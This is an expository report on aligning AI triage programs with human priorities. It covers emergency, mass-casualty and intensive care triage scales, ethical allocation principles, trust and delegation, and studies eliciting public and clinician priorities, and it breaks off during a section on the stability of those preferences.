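# Aligning AI decisions in medical triage: value elicitation, trust and delegation

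## Triage and the value judgements inside it

Triage is the practice of sorting patients by priority when there are too few staff or beds, or too little time, to treat everyone at once. Nurses do it at the entrance to an emergency department, paramedics at the scene of a train crash, and intensive care doctors when ventilators run short. Armies already sorted their wounded before the French army surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey changed the practice around the end of the eighteenth century. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) recounts that he added the rule of treating the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank. The rule is a moral one, because no examination of their wounds could show that a bleeding private should be treated before a colonel with a broken wrist.

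According to Basu, emergency departments, nurse phone lines, patient portals and consumer chatbots increasingly use programs that estimate urgency, sometimes before any clinician has seen the patient. Aligning such a program means making its choices match the priorities of some person or group, which requires knowing which parts of a triage decision are priorities. Evidence can in principle settle the factual questions of how sick a patient is and how likely they are to survive with and without treatment, but who should go first, given the answers, is a separate question.

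### Three settings

Emergency departments in many countries grade arriving patients on a five-level acuity scale. In the United States 94% of them use the Emergency Severity Index, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The nurse works through four decision points in order:

- **A.** A patient who needs an immediate life-saving intervention, such as help with breathing, gets level 1.
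- **B.** A patient who is at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress gets level 2.
- **C.** For everyone else the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the visit will take. Blood tests count as one resource however many the doctor orders, and an X-ray adds a second. Two or more resources mean level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5.
- **D.** Abnormal vital signs (in an adult, a pulse above 100, for instance) prompt the nurse to reconsider the level.

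Most of this is prediction. But severe pain can put a patient at level 2 even when they are in no particular danger, because the scale's designers chose to give some weight to suffering as well as risk.

The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales attach an expected waiting time to each level. The American index does not, and the Emergency Nurses Association insists that the level describe the patient's risk, not the state of the department. Nurses in crowded departments had been assigning levels according to how many beds were free, and the current edition of the index drops wording that encouraged this. This separates a record of fact (this patient is a level 2) from a decision about the queue (this level 2 patient will have to wait).

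The level is a factual claim, so it can be wrong. Under-triage gives a patient a lower priority than their condition warrants, and over-triage gives a higher one. Basu cites a 2023 audit of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments, which found under-triage in 3.3% of visits and over-triage in 28.9%. Under-triage makes the patient wait too long, while over-triage makes everyone else wait longer. An audit can't determine how many cases of over-triage are worth accepting to prevent one case of under-triage.

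*Mass Casualty Triage* (2008) describes how the aim shifts in a mass-casualty incident from the best outcome for each patient to the best outcome for the greatest number. In it, a committee of US emergency and trauma organisations proposed a national guideline called SALT (sort, assess, life-saving interventions, treatment and/or transport). Responders first call out for people who can walk to go to a particular spot and for the rest to wave. They then go to those who do neither, or who are visibly losing a lot of blood. They carry out quick interventions, such as stopping a major haemorrhage or opening an airway, before assigning each person to one of five categories: minimal (green), delayed (yellow), immediate (red), expectant (grey) or dead (black).

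In Mayo Clinic's flowchart, *SALT Mass Casualty Triage*, the only difference between an "immediate" casualty and an "expectant" one is that the immediate casualty is likely to survive given current resources. A person with the same wounds can therefore be tagged red (immediate) at a scene with sixteen ambulances and grey (expectant) at a scene with four. The flowchart doesn't define "likely" as a percentage, so the responder has to choose the threshold.

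The committee also found no accepted measure of whether a mass-casualty triage decision is correct. Researchers had studied a 2002 train crash where responders used an older system called START. They compared the tags of 132 patients with their outcomes and judged 64 tags correct, 65 too high and 3 too low. This comparison tests how well responders judged severity, but not whether the scarce ambulances went to the right people.

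Military practice has been moving away from the five categories. *Triage in Action* (2025), a review of recent military incidents, found that responders did not use the formal tools with coloured tags in 93% of cases, and that they preferred a simple split between urgent and nonurgent. Current US guidance, in JTS/CoTCCC's *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines*, builds on this preference. Responders first find and treat the casualties who are dying now, then sort everyone into urgent, priority and routine. The routine category includes both people with minimal injuries and expectant casualties, for whom responders will minimise life-saving treatment. The least and most badly hurt can therefore share a label, which makes sense only if the label records priority for treatment rather than severity of injury.

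Intensive care triage relies on scores such as the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds the grades into a total from 0 to 24, with higher totals for sicker patients. US states and hospitals keep "crisis standards of care" for emergencies that overwhelm them. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains that these standards replace first-come, first-served with giving beds and ventilators to the patients most likely to survive. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 20 of 26 COVID-19 ventilator policies used SOFA for this purpose, although its creators designed it to describe organ failure, not to predict death. The updated version released in 2025 is still meant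 to be descriptive, according to *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025).

A triage policy turns scores into decisions by grouping them into priority tiers. Miller and colleagues compared three widely copied schemes, from Maryland, Pennsylvania and New York. A score of 8 puts a patient in the top tier in Maryland but the second tier in Pennsylvania and New York. A score of 12 puts a patient in the bottom tier in Pennsylvania and New York, but not in Maryland. In the study's records of US intensive care from 2014 and 2015, about half of the patients scoring 12 or more survived, so each cut-off involves a judgement about how low a patient's chance of survival must be to justify lower priority.

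### Principles for deciding who comes first

"There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation," wrote Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*. They sort the proposals that people have made into eight principles under four aims:

- Treating people equally: a lottery, or first-come, first-served.
- Favouring the worst off: the sickest first, or the youngest first.
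- Maximising total benefit: saving the most lives, or the most years of life.
- Promoting and rewarding social usefulness: priority for people who will help others (instrumental value), or for people who already have (reciprocity).

Persad and colleagues call a principle insufficient if it omits something morally relevant, and flawed if it includes something irrelevant. An insufficient principle can still be combined with others, but a flawed one makes any combination flawed. A lottery is quick and hard to corrupt, but it is insufficient because it ignores the difference between a person who would gain 40 years of life and one who would gain four months. First-come, first-served is flawed in practice because it favours people with the money, connections and free time to get to the front. Saving the most lives and saving the most life-years are both relevant, but they can conflict. Saving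 one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years yields more life-years than saving three 70-year-olds who would each live another 10, and Persad and colleagues say the right choice is unclear to them.

Persad and colleagues give social usefulness a narrower role. They treat as a warning the Seattle committee that gave out scarce dialysis places in the 1960s partly on social worth, favouring parents and churchgoers. They would allow instrumental value only in some public health emergencies, for example to prioritise vaccine workers in a pandemic, and reciprocity only for irreplaceable people who have made serious sacrifices.

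Persad and colleagues' most contested verdict is that treating the sickest first is inherently flawed. The rule ignores how much treatment will help, and it considers only who is sickest now. A liver given to an acutely ill patient today is lost to someone with a slowly progressing disease, who may be worse off later. This argument is strongest where scarcity is permanent, as with organs. Persad and colleagues list "makes sense in temporary scarcity" among the rule's advantages, and in an emergency department a patient who waits will usually still be seen. After a bombing, however, people who miss out on an hour of surgery may not get another.

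Others reject the verdict altogether. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* notes that ethicists dispute the 2009 conclusions in many ways. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* ties sickest-first to the Hippocratic Oath and human dignity, and adds that withdrawing treatment from a patient in need to give it to someone with a better prognosis violates the equal worth of lives.

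Persad and colleagues recommend the "complete lives system", which combines youngest-first, prognosis, number of lives and a lottery, and adds instrumental value in emergencies. It gives the best chances to people between roughly 15 and 40. They answer the charge of ageism by arguing that everyone passes through every age, so a 65-year-old who yields to a 25-year-old was once 25 too. US pandemic planners mostly did not follow them on life-years. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that the published protocols aimed to save as many lives as possible, and that the alternative of saving the most life-years was widely rejected.

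Even "worst off" has no fixed meaning. It can mean those who are sickest now or those who have lived the fewest years. A later list of values by Emanuel and Persad, reproduced in *Drug Shortage and Ethical Issues*, instead includes mitigating disadvantage related to income, race, ethnicity or religion. Anyone instructing a system to favour the worst off would need to specify which meaning they intend.

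### Three casualties and one hour

*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes favouring the worst off and maximising benefit as "often at odds". In an invented example of this conflict, a surgical team has one hour. Casualty A needs all of it, and surgery would raise A's chance of survival from 10% to 50%. Casualties B and C need half an hour each, and surgery would raise each one's chance from 60% to 90%.

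Operating on A adds 0.4 expected lives, while operating on B and C adds 0.3 each, or 0.6 in total. Of the three people, the team can expect 1.7 to survive if it chooses A and 1.9 if it chooses B and C. But A is the worst off and has more to gain than either B or C.

| Principle | Choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Depends on the draw | A coin toss gives A one chance in two; drawing one name from three gives A one in three |
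| First-come, first-served | Whoever arrived first | Survival chances play no part |
| Sickest first | A | 10% without surgery, against 60% |
| Youngest first | Open | Needs their ages |
| Most lives | B and C | 0.6 expected lives against 0.4 |
| Most life-years | B and C, if all have equal years ahead | Changes to A if A would have more than 1.5 times as many years left as each of the others |
| Instrumental value | Open | Favours B and C if B, say, is a medic who could soon treat others |
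| Reciprocity | Open | Favours A if A was hurt while rescuing people |

A team need not pick a single row. It might care about total benefit but give extra weight to the person in most danger. If it multiplies A's gain by a weight *w*, it should choose A whenever 0.4*w* is greater than 0.6, which means whenever *w* is above 1.5. Scans and blood tests can't show whether 1.5 is too much. A factual correction can also reverse the choice. If surgery would actually raise A's chance to 75%, A's gain becomes 0.65, and a team that only counts lives should switch to A. Two surgeons arguing over these casualties might disagree about the prognosis or about the weight, and better evidence would settle only a disagreement about the prognosis.

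Existing triage categories do not settle the case. All three casualties could qualify for level 1 in an emergency department, or for a red tag at the scene, and *Mass Casualty Triage* acknowledges that most systems do not rank people within a category. Under strict equality, as *Emergency department triage* describes it, the longer operation A needs would not count against A. Crisis standards for intensive care would favour B and C, because they rank patients by likelihood of survival. This differs from ranking by benefit, since a patient whose chance would rise from 90% to 95% has the best odds of anyone here but gains the least.

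### Difficult decisions

The choice between A and the other two is a difficult decision in the sense that trusted experts disagree about it and there is no agreed right answer. The idea comes from Matt Turek, who managed In the Moment, a research programme on triage algorithms at DARPA, the US defence research agency. His version, in DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), makes the slightly stronger claim that no correct answer exists, and adds uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values as sources of the difficulty. The weaker wording is safer because a correct answer may exist even when people don't agree on it. Disagreement over A, B and C also doesn't make every option acceptable, since nobody defends leaving the operating table empty for the hour.

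Difficult triage decisions also arise in routine care. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describes a primary care doctor with one free half-hour tomorrow and two patients who want it. One is a 58-year-old man with osteoporosis and high cholesterol, and the other is a 72-year-old man whose diabetes is poorly controlled despite insulin. Kohane writes that doctors often disagree about such pairs because they attach different importance to urgency, the years of life a younger patient stands to gain, and the cost of a hospital stay that an earlier visit might prevent. Clinicians make thousands of these choices a day, but developers of triage programs have no agreed set of correct answers for training or testing. The paper used the judgements of one clinician, Kohane, who acknowledged that other clinicians would have chosen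 differently.

### Trust, reliance and delegation

If there are no known correct answers to check decisions against, people have to decide on other grounds how large a role to give a machine. Trust, reliance and delegation are easily confused here. Trust is a belief that a decision-maker can be relied on, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate it. Reliance is behaviour, such as following, checking or overriding a machine's advice. Delegation means handing the decision over to another person or a machine.

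How much people trust a system and how much they delegate to it can differ. A surgeon may think highly of a program and still check each recommendation, because checking takes ten seconds. Another may doubt the same program but follow it at the end of a long night, with no time to work out an alternative. A medic with forty casualties may delegate half of them to a system they trust only moderately, if those casualties would otherwise go unseen for an hour. How people rate their trust in a system is therefore weak evidence of how they will use it, and vice versa.

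The machine can also have different degrees of authority. A system that advises might show the surgical team the figures 0.4 and 0.6 and leave the choice to them. A system that acts under supervision would book B and C into the operating theatre unless someone stopped it. A system that acts alone would book them with nobody able to intervene. The last two are algorithmic decision-makers, meaning software that chooses an action rather than only supplying information. DARPA reports that Turek expected In the Moment's research to support both semi-automated systems, which people can override, and fully automated ones.

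An advisory system can influence a decision even when a person has the last word. Seeing 0.4 against 0.6 nudges the team towards counting lives, while a screen showing each casualty's chance of dying without surgery would push it the other way. A system that is officially advisory can also end up determining what happens to a patient without human review. Basu points out that an algorithm's first estimate can decide whether a patient reaches a clinician quickly or waits unseen in an inbox. If a portal marks a message "routine" and no clinician opens it until the next day, nobody has the chance to overrule the label in time.

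## Eliciting patient priorities from the public and from clinicians

Any program that ranks patients applies some set of priorities, even if nobody deliberately chose them. Developers who want it to follow the priorities of a community or a profession have to find out what those are through questions, choices or discussion, a process researchers call value elicitation. Asking people which features of a patient matter provides only some of the information needed. Most will say that the chance of survival matters, and many will say that having young children does, but a triage rule also needs a measure of how much one matters relative to the other. In the example of the three casualties, that measure was the weight *w* that a surgical team gave to the person in most danger.

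### How a discrete choice experiment works

A discrete choice experiment estimates such weights by having respondents choose between patients described in pairs, then fitting a statistical model to their choices. In *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, Street, Street and Flynn (2021) report one run online in July 2020, in which 306 members of the Australian public had to choose which of two patients would get the last intensive care bed in a COVID-19 surge.

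The researchers start by choosing attributes. Street and colleagues took theirs from guidance for Australian and New Zealand intensive care doctors. These were age, occupation, caring responsibilities, health before infection, and chance of survival if given a bed. They left out social deprivation, which the guidance mentions, because they saw no way to describe it without mentioning wealth, ethnicity and other discriminatory details. An attribute that researchers leave out gets no weight, however much people care about it. Researchers also set levels for each attribute, such as seven ages from 25 to 85 and survival chances of 5%, 25% and 50%.

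These levels combine into 3,150 possible patients and almost five million pairs, though some of the patients, such as an 85-year-old with a toddler, are implausible. Street and colleagues used a standard design to select 98 pairs that would let them separate the effects of the attributes. They split these into seven sets of 14, since respondents can usually manage only about 15. Every set included pairs that matched on at least one attribute, so that nobody could answer every question by looking at a single attribute such as age.

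Respondents imagined they were lay members of a hospital ethics committee deciding who would get a bed, knowing that the patient who didn't get it would probably die. They had to pick someone each time, but could say afterwards that tossing a coin would have been fairer.

The last step is to fit a model, usually a logit model. It gives each patient a score *U*, the sum of the patient's attributes multiplied by their weights, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

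P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

Suppose the weights (invented here) are 0.4 for every 10 percentage points of survival chance, −0.2 for every decade of age, and 0.5 for having a young child. Patient A is 70, has a 50% chance of survival and has no children. Patient B is 40, has a 25% chance and has a young child.

- U_A = (0.4 × 5) − (0.2 × 7) = 0.6
- U_B = (0.4 × 2.5) − (0.2 × 4) + 0.5 = 0.7
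- P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.1)) ≈ 0.475

The model predicts that about 47% of choices will go to A. If B had no child, U_B would fall to 0.2 and A's share would rise to about 60%. A's share would be 50% if the scores were equal and 88% if A led by 2 points. The weights also imply that a difference of 10 percentage points in survival chance counts as much as a 20-year difference in age.

A real study runs this calculation backwards. The researchers know the choices, and software searches for the weights that make those choices most probable.

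### The last bed in Australia

Street and colleagues measured each weight against a reference patient who was 25, out of work since before the pandemic, without dependents, in excellent earlier health and with a 50% chance of survival. Some of the average weights were:

| Difference from the reference patient | Weight |
|---|---|
| 25% chance of survival | −0.52 |
| 5% chance of survival | −1.18 |
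| Aged 65 | −0.40 |
| Aged 85 | −0.89 |
| Youngest child aged 5 to 12 | +0.96 |
| Carer for a dependent adult | +0.54 |
| Frontline health worker | +0.13 (not statistically significant) |

The weight on parenthood is very large. Suppose two patients are alike in age, job and earlier health, but one has a 50% chance of survival and no dependents, while the other has a 25% chance and a child of primary school age. With these weights, the formula predicts that about 61% of choices would go to the parent.

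But averages can mislead when people disagree, so Street and colleagues also fitted a latent class model, which identifies groups of respondents who seem to share a set of weights. Three groups fitted the data best. The first (27%) cared most about survival chances and gave patients lower priority for their age only from about 65. The second (41%) also cared about survival, but gave patients lower priority from age 45 and somewhat favoured frontline health workers. The third (32%) showed no clear pattern and even slightly favoured patients with a 5% chance of survival. Street and colleagues suspect that some members of this group misread the percentages or found it hard to engage with the task.

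One pair compared a 25-year-old health worker who cared for a dependent adult and had a 25% chance with an unemployed 65-year-old who had a small child and a 50% chance. In the first group, 9 of the 11 people who saw this pair chose the 65-year-old, while 13 of 17 in the second group chose the 25-year-old. The average weights gave almost exactly even odds of choosing either patient, which describes neither group. Age, gender, education and the other personal details respondents reported barely predicted their group, so a developer couldn't guess a person's priorities from a demographic profile.

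### Two surveys of the British public

Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) asked simpler questions in *Which factors should be included in triage?* They gave 763 UK adults a series of dilemmas, each with one ventilator and two patients who differed in a single respect. Respondents could choose either patient or toss a coin.

Most participants chose whichever patient would gain more from treatment. Between 72% and 93% favoured the one more likely to survive, but when the chances were 51% and 49%, about half tossed a coin. Between 71% and 79% favoured the younger patient even when both had the same survival chance and life expectancy, though 65% tossed a coin between a 72-year-old and a 71-year-old. Between 88% and 94% favoured patients who needed the ventilator for less time, which would free it for others. Participants chose the patient with three young children 80% of the time and the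 health worker 63% of the time.

Respondents were more divided on disability. In three of four dilemmas, about as many chose to toss a coin as chose the less disabled patient. In the fourth, 74% preferred a patient without a disability to one with a profound learning disability.

This design shows the direction of a preference, but not how much of one attribute people would trade for another. If 80% favour a parent and 93% favour a patient with a much better prognosis, we still can't infer how they would prioritise a parent with a poor prognosis. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which researchers usually address with a choice experiment.

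In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) asked 525 people in the UK to name features that should and should not count, without giving them a list to choose from. Participants most often named age as a feature that should count (81%), followed by general health and the prospect of recovery, and most often named race as one that should not (56%). The instructions used age as their example, which may partly explain why it ranked first.

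A second sample of 505 people then rated 30 of these features from −3 (strongly against giving the patient a ventilator) to +3 (strongly in favour). Pregnancy came second with an average of 1.98, although only 3% of the first sample had thought of it, so what comes to mind first is evidently a poor guide to what people care about most.

Respondents gave the highest rating, 2.02, to patients who would die very soon without a ventilator, and the third highest to those who had waited a long time. While 51% of respondents counted a low chance of survival against a patient, 28% counted it in the patient's favour, perhaps because they saw such a patient as worse off. Respondents also took blame into account, marking patients down for a past violent crime (−0.65) and for catching the virus through needless risks (−0.41). Neither factor appears in the British Medical Association guidance that Chan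 and colleagues used for comparison.

The two surveys seem to contradict each other on age. Only 21% of Chan and colleagues' respondents would count being older against a patient, whereas more than 70% of Wilkinson and colleagues' respondents chose the younger of two patients when the age gap was large. Both samples came from the UK in 2020, so the difference most likely comes from how the question was asked. Someone can think that age should not count against anyone and still choose the person who has lived less when only one of two can live. Triage requires choosing between patients, which is a reason to give more weight to answers about pairs. But a rating lets people say that a feature should play no part at all, and a forced choice partly hides that opinion.

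### What intensive care doctors weigh

Bassford, Krucien and colleagues (2019), in *U.K. Intensivists’ Preferences for Patient Admission to ICU*, ran a choice experiment in 2016 with 303 senior intensive care doctors. They drew the attributes from 88 earlier studies and from observing and interviewing doctors at two hospitals. The fieldwork added a factor that was absent from the earlier studies, which was how ill the patient looked to the referring doctor. Each respondent saw 12 pairs of patients and said whether they would admit each patient and which should have priority.

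Bassford and colleagues calculate each attribute's relative importance as the gap between its highest and lowest weight, expressed as a percentage of the sum of the gaps for all eight attributes. If all attributes were equally important, each would score 12.5%. Age came first at 23.9%, followed by the family's views at 19.9% and the severity of the patient's main long-term illness at 17.9%. The severity of the acute illness, as measured by vital signs and an early warning score, accounted for only 7.5%. The odds of admission for a 39-year-old were 12 times those for an 89-year-old.

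The same calculation on Street and colleagues' average weights gives 33% for survival chance, 27% each for age and caring responsibilities, 8% for occupation and 5% for earlier health. These percentages depend on which other attributes each experiment includes and how far apart the levels are, so they don't show that doctors and the public care about age about equally. If every patient had been between 60 and 70, age would have looked far less important in both experiments.

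The doctors disagreed among themselves as well. About a third decided mainly by age, and another 31% gave it extra weight. A further 17% gave fairly equal attention to all eight attributes, and 18% mostly followed the family.

A large weight on age can also be interpreted in more than one way. Bassford and colleagues suggest that some consultants may be discriminating against older patients, consciously or not, and that others may habitually use age as a proxy for the ability to recover, even when the description already covers fitness and illness. Members of the public also bring their own assumptions. In *Understanding citizens’ preferences for prioritising patients*, Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog (2026) had 25 Dutch citizens think aloud while choosing between surgical patients. Some disregarded the statement that surgery would not change how long a breast cancer patient lived,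 because they didn't believe it, and others wanted to know about jobs, families or smoking. The weight on a listed attribute can therefore include assumptions that weren't in the description.

Some software already uses weights elicited from clinicians. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) asked 36 intensive care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals to choose, in 25 invented cases, between continuing life support, continuing it for a trial week and withdrawing it. Age and the values of the patient or family were among the strongest influences on their choices. Doctors can now enter a case on a web page, which uses a model fitted to these choices to predict the percentage of colleagues who would choose each option. In one example, the page predicted that only 9% would continue treatment. This figure estimates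 what these 36 doctors and others like them would choose, but doesn't show whether the 9% are right. Even within this small sample, doctors still training in intensive care gave more weight to frailty than their seniors did.

### Where the public and clinicians differ

The British public and British doctors appear to differ on urgency. The public rated imminent death as the strongest reason for giving someone a ventilator, while the doctors ranked the measured severity of the acute illness near the bottom of their list. The doctors may have been thinking that the sickest patients often die despite treatment.

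The public and doctors also differed on length of treatment. Large majorities of Wilkinson and colleagues' respondents favoured patients who would need the ventilator for less time, but the expected length of stay had no significant effect on the Dutch doctors' decisions. However, the doctors were deciding whether to stop treating one patient, and nobody was described as waiting for the bed. The British doctors gave great weight to families' views, partly because UK law requires them to consult the family when a patient can't decide, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues had ruled the issue out by telling respondents that every patient wanted treatment. None of these experiments gave the same pairs to both groups, so some of the differences may come from the questions rather than the people.

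Public preferences contrast most clearly with professional guidance. Members of the public repeatedly favour people with dependents, whereas triage guidelines seldom mention dependents or consider them only when patients are otherwise equal. Street and colleagues conclude that the Australian guidance probably gives caring responsibilities too little weight. Chan and colleagues suggest that childcare and eldercare could count as essential services, like transport and electricity, whose workers the British Medical Association would already put first.

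### Breaking ties

A triage protocol needs a tie-breaker when two patients rank equally on medical criteria. *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols* (Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and Bouthillier, 2023) reviewed 20 public consultations from the pandemic, most of them online surveys. Roughly half favoured people who had lived through fewer stages of life, and slightly fewer favoured youth in itself. The consultations also recorded arguments for and against these criteria.

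| Tie-breaker | Arguments in favour | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patient first | Older people have already had the chance to live through more of life; age affects prognosis | Discriminates against older people |
| Health workers first | Gratitude for the risks they took; once recovered, they can save others | Hard to say who was most exposed; they may not return to work in time |
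| Parents and carers first | Other people depend on them | People without dependents deserve an equal chance |
| Lottery | Treats everyone equally once other criteria run out | Seems inappropriate when lives are at stake |
| First-come, first-served | Some respondents prefer it to a lottery | Favours people who are better off |
| Good conduct first | Rewards people who followed health rules | Hard to separate from judging a person's social worth |

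Nationality came up in four of the consultations. Respondents favoured their compatriots in three of them and made no distinction in the fourth, from Iran.

Many ethicists prefer a lottery for real ties because it is impartial and inexpensive, but the public tends to dislike it. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15,380 people in 14 countries. Everyone read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Half of the participants, chosen at random, were told that the clinic would draw names. The other half were told that independent doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and pick those who would benefit most. Each person saw only one version, so reading about the doctors' selection could not lower anyone's rating of the lottery.

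On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the committee. The committee scored higher in every country. The gap ranged from 7 points in India, where it could have been due to chance, to 32 in Spain. Average agreement with the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India.

This is good evidence that people prefer expert selection when they believe experts can tell who will benefit. It is weaker evidence about true ties, because the wording implied that the committee could find meaningful differences among a thousand nurses. Thomas and colleagues note that support might have been closer if respondents had known how hard that is. When Wilkinson and colleagues made two patients nearly identical, half or more of the respondents were happy to toss a coin. But in an earlier experiment that Thomas and colleagues describe, most of the Dutch students considered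 two patients equally deserving, and only 17% used a coin to decide between them.

### Deliberation in Maryland

In all these surveys people answer alone, usually within minutes. Deliberative methods give participants information and time to discuss before they judge. *Adding epitope compatibility to deceased donor kidney allocation criteria*, an account of a Canadian deliberation on organ allocation, describes the usual format as a structured discussion among 25 to 30 members of the public. This format differs from a focus group because participants get more information, talk for longer and produce recommendations for policymakers.

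Researchers in Maryland wanted to know how residents would share out ventilators in a severe influenza pandemic. They first piloted their method in an affluent suburb and an inner-city neighbourhood. *The Community Speaks* (Daugherty Biddison, 2014) reports that participants in both places reasoned largely from their experience of where they lived. Between 2012 and 2014, the team held eight forums for the public and seven for health and disaster professionals, with 324 participants in total.

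Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, later repeated the process with 30 people in Texas and describe its steps:

1. Participants read a background document and hear an expert explain the scenario.
2. In groups of four to seven, they discuss what to do when there are too few ventilators, considering six principles.
3. Each group puts questions to a panel of clinicians, ethicists and disaster experts.
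4. The groups then discuss whether doctors may ever disconnect a patient who would die without the ventilator so that someone else in the same danger can use it.

In surveys, 71% of Maryland participants said that the chance of surviving the current illness should often or always guide the decision, and 56% said the same of long-term survival. Only 21% chose first-come, first-served, and 4% chose a lottery. Most participants (63%) said that some situations justified taking a ventilator away, 22% said that none did, and the rest were unsure.

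The discussions revealed concerns that a fixed list of options would have missed. In *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources*, Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues (2017) report that participants first tried to avoid the dilemma by asking whether patients could take turns on a ventilator. Many wanted the right to pass their own ventilator to a relative or to someone in greater need. They feared that uninsured patients would be disadvantaged or that rich patients would buy access, and some did not want ventilators going to prisoners or to people from neighbouring states. Lay participants doubted that it was moral to remove a ventilator, especially from a patient who wasn't getting worse. The professionals worried more about the legal consequences and the distress that removing one would cause them.

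Two expert working groups then turned these findings into recommendations. The framework follows the participants' views by combining several principles, with survival first, and by using objective measurements where possible, because people had feared biased judgements. It departs from their views on three points. It recommends a lottery over first-come, first-served for patients with similar survival prospects, although far more participants had rejected the lottery. It rules out passing a ventilator to a chosen person. And it allows doctors to reallocate ventilators, cautiously and after a minimum trial period, because otherwise later patients would have no chance of getting one. Biddison, Gwon and Schoch-Spana (2018), in *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters*, conclude that policymakers should be aware of how the values of both the public and front-line clinicians can differ from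 expert guidance.

A large survey with a well-matched sample can estimate how common a view is, and a choice experiment can also estimate how strongly people hold it relative to other concerns. Neither can do much to correct a respondent's misunderstanding of the percentages. A deliberative forum is likely to reveal such misunderstandings, along with people's reasons and the conditions they attach to their views. The Texas participants mostly accepted removing a ventilator if the patient was not improving and if doctors had explained the possibility at the outset. Policymakers can use these conditions more readily than a figure of 62% in favour on its own.

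Forums are a poor way to measure how widely views are shared, however. Thirty Texans, 70% of them college graduates, cannot represent Central Texas, and Schoch-Spana and colleagues call their findings suggestive. *Including the public in pandemic planning*, which reports on Australian forums, raises the same concern about small groups and notes doubts about whether citizens' juries lead people to reason well. Organisers also choose the experts and the briefing. It is probably more sensible to hold forums first, to learn which options and conditions people care about, and then survey how widely others share those concerns.

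### Why a majority is not enough

Even if a flawless survey found a clear majority for some priority, hospitals would need a further reason to adopt it, because a vote gives little protection to a group that is always outnumbered. The 74% who preferred a patient without a disability to one with a profound learning disability were choosing between people with the same chance of survival. That figure shows what most respondents would do, but a doctor couldn't offer it as a reason to the family of the patient who was not chosen. The same goes for majorities who favour compatriots, and for the committee in Seattle that once favoured churchgoers for dialysis.

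Wilkinson and colleagues point out that majority views may also rest on a misunderstanding of the facts or the ethical considerations. They suspect, for instance, that some Americans who supported treating the sickest first in another survey assumed that the sickest would benefit most, which is often false.

It may not be clear which majority to follow. Whether British respondents seemed to hold old age against a patient depended on how researchers asked the question. Wilkinson and colleagues list earlier consultations in which residents of Washington state wanted priority for health workers and residents of Minnesota opposed priority for key workers. Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues, after five years of consulting the public, write that opinion varies between populations and over time and "does not necessarily reflect what ought to be done".

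A defender of majority rule can reply that hospitals have to adopt some policy, and that where competent people disagree, the public has a better claim to decide than a committee of experts because the public will live or die by the result. This reply has force, and Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues accept a limited version of it, regarding public values as central to choosing among approaches that are all ethically permissible. But somebody first has to work out which approaches are permissible, and that can't be done by counting preferences.

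Priority for parents shows how public support and ethical argument can work together. Its popularity in Australia, Britain and Texas is a good reason to reopen a question that most guidelines had passed over. The argument for it is that children would lose a parent if the patient died. Participants in Iran and Thailand objected that a childless person's life is worth just as much. Public support can be a reason to consider a criterion, and if the arguments also favour it, the case for including it becomes strong.

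Clinicians' preferences need the same scrutiny. A doctor's training is a good reason to trust their estimate that an 80-year-old has a 25% chance of survival, but it gives them no special authority on whether age should also lower the patient's priority once that estimate is known.

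## How stable and complete elicited priorities are

Most surveys of triage priorities ask each person each question once, so a program built on the answers reflects whatever people happened to think that day. Psychologists check whether answers are stable by asking the same people the same question again and measuring how often the answers match, which they call test-retest reliability. Elicited priorities should also be complete, meaning that the recorded answers capture what made people choose as they did.

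Researchers have studied both problems closely in kidney allocation by asking volunteers which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The choice has the same form as deciding who gets the last intensive care bed, except that the patient who misses out can often survive for years on dialysis.

### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) report two studies in which participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They expected three of the six pairs to have an obvious answer and three to divide people.

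A person's stability on a pair is the share of times they chose the patient they chose more often, so it runs from 50% to 100%. The analysis covered everyone who answered at least 300 questions, which was 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. The second study gave these results:

| Pair | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
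| Clear 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Clear 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Contested 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the most evenly split pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. About one answer in seven went against the person's own usual choice. In the first study, only one pair really divided people, and stability on that pair was 90%.

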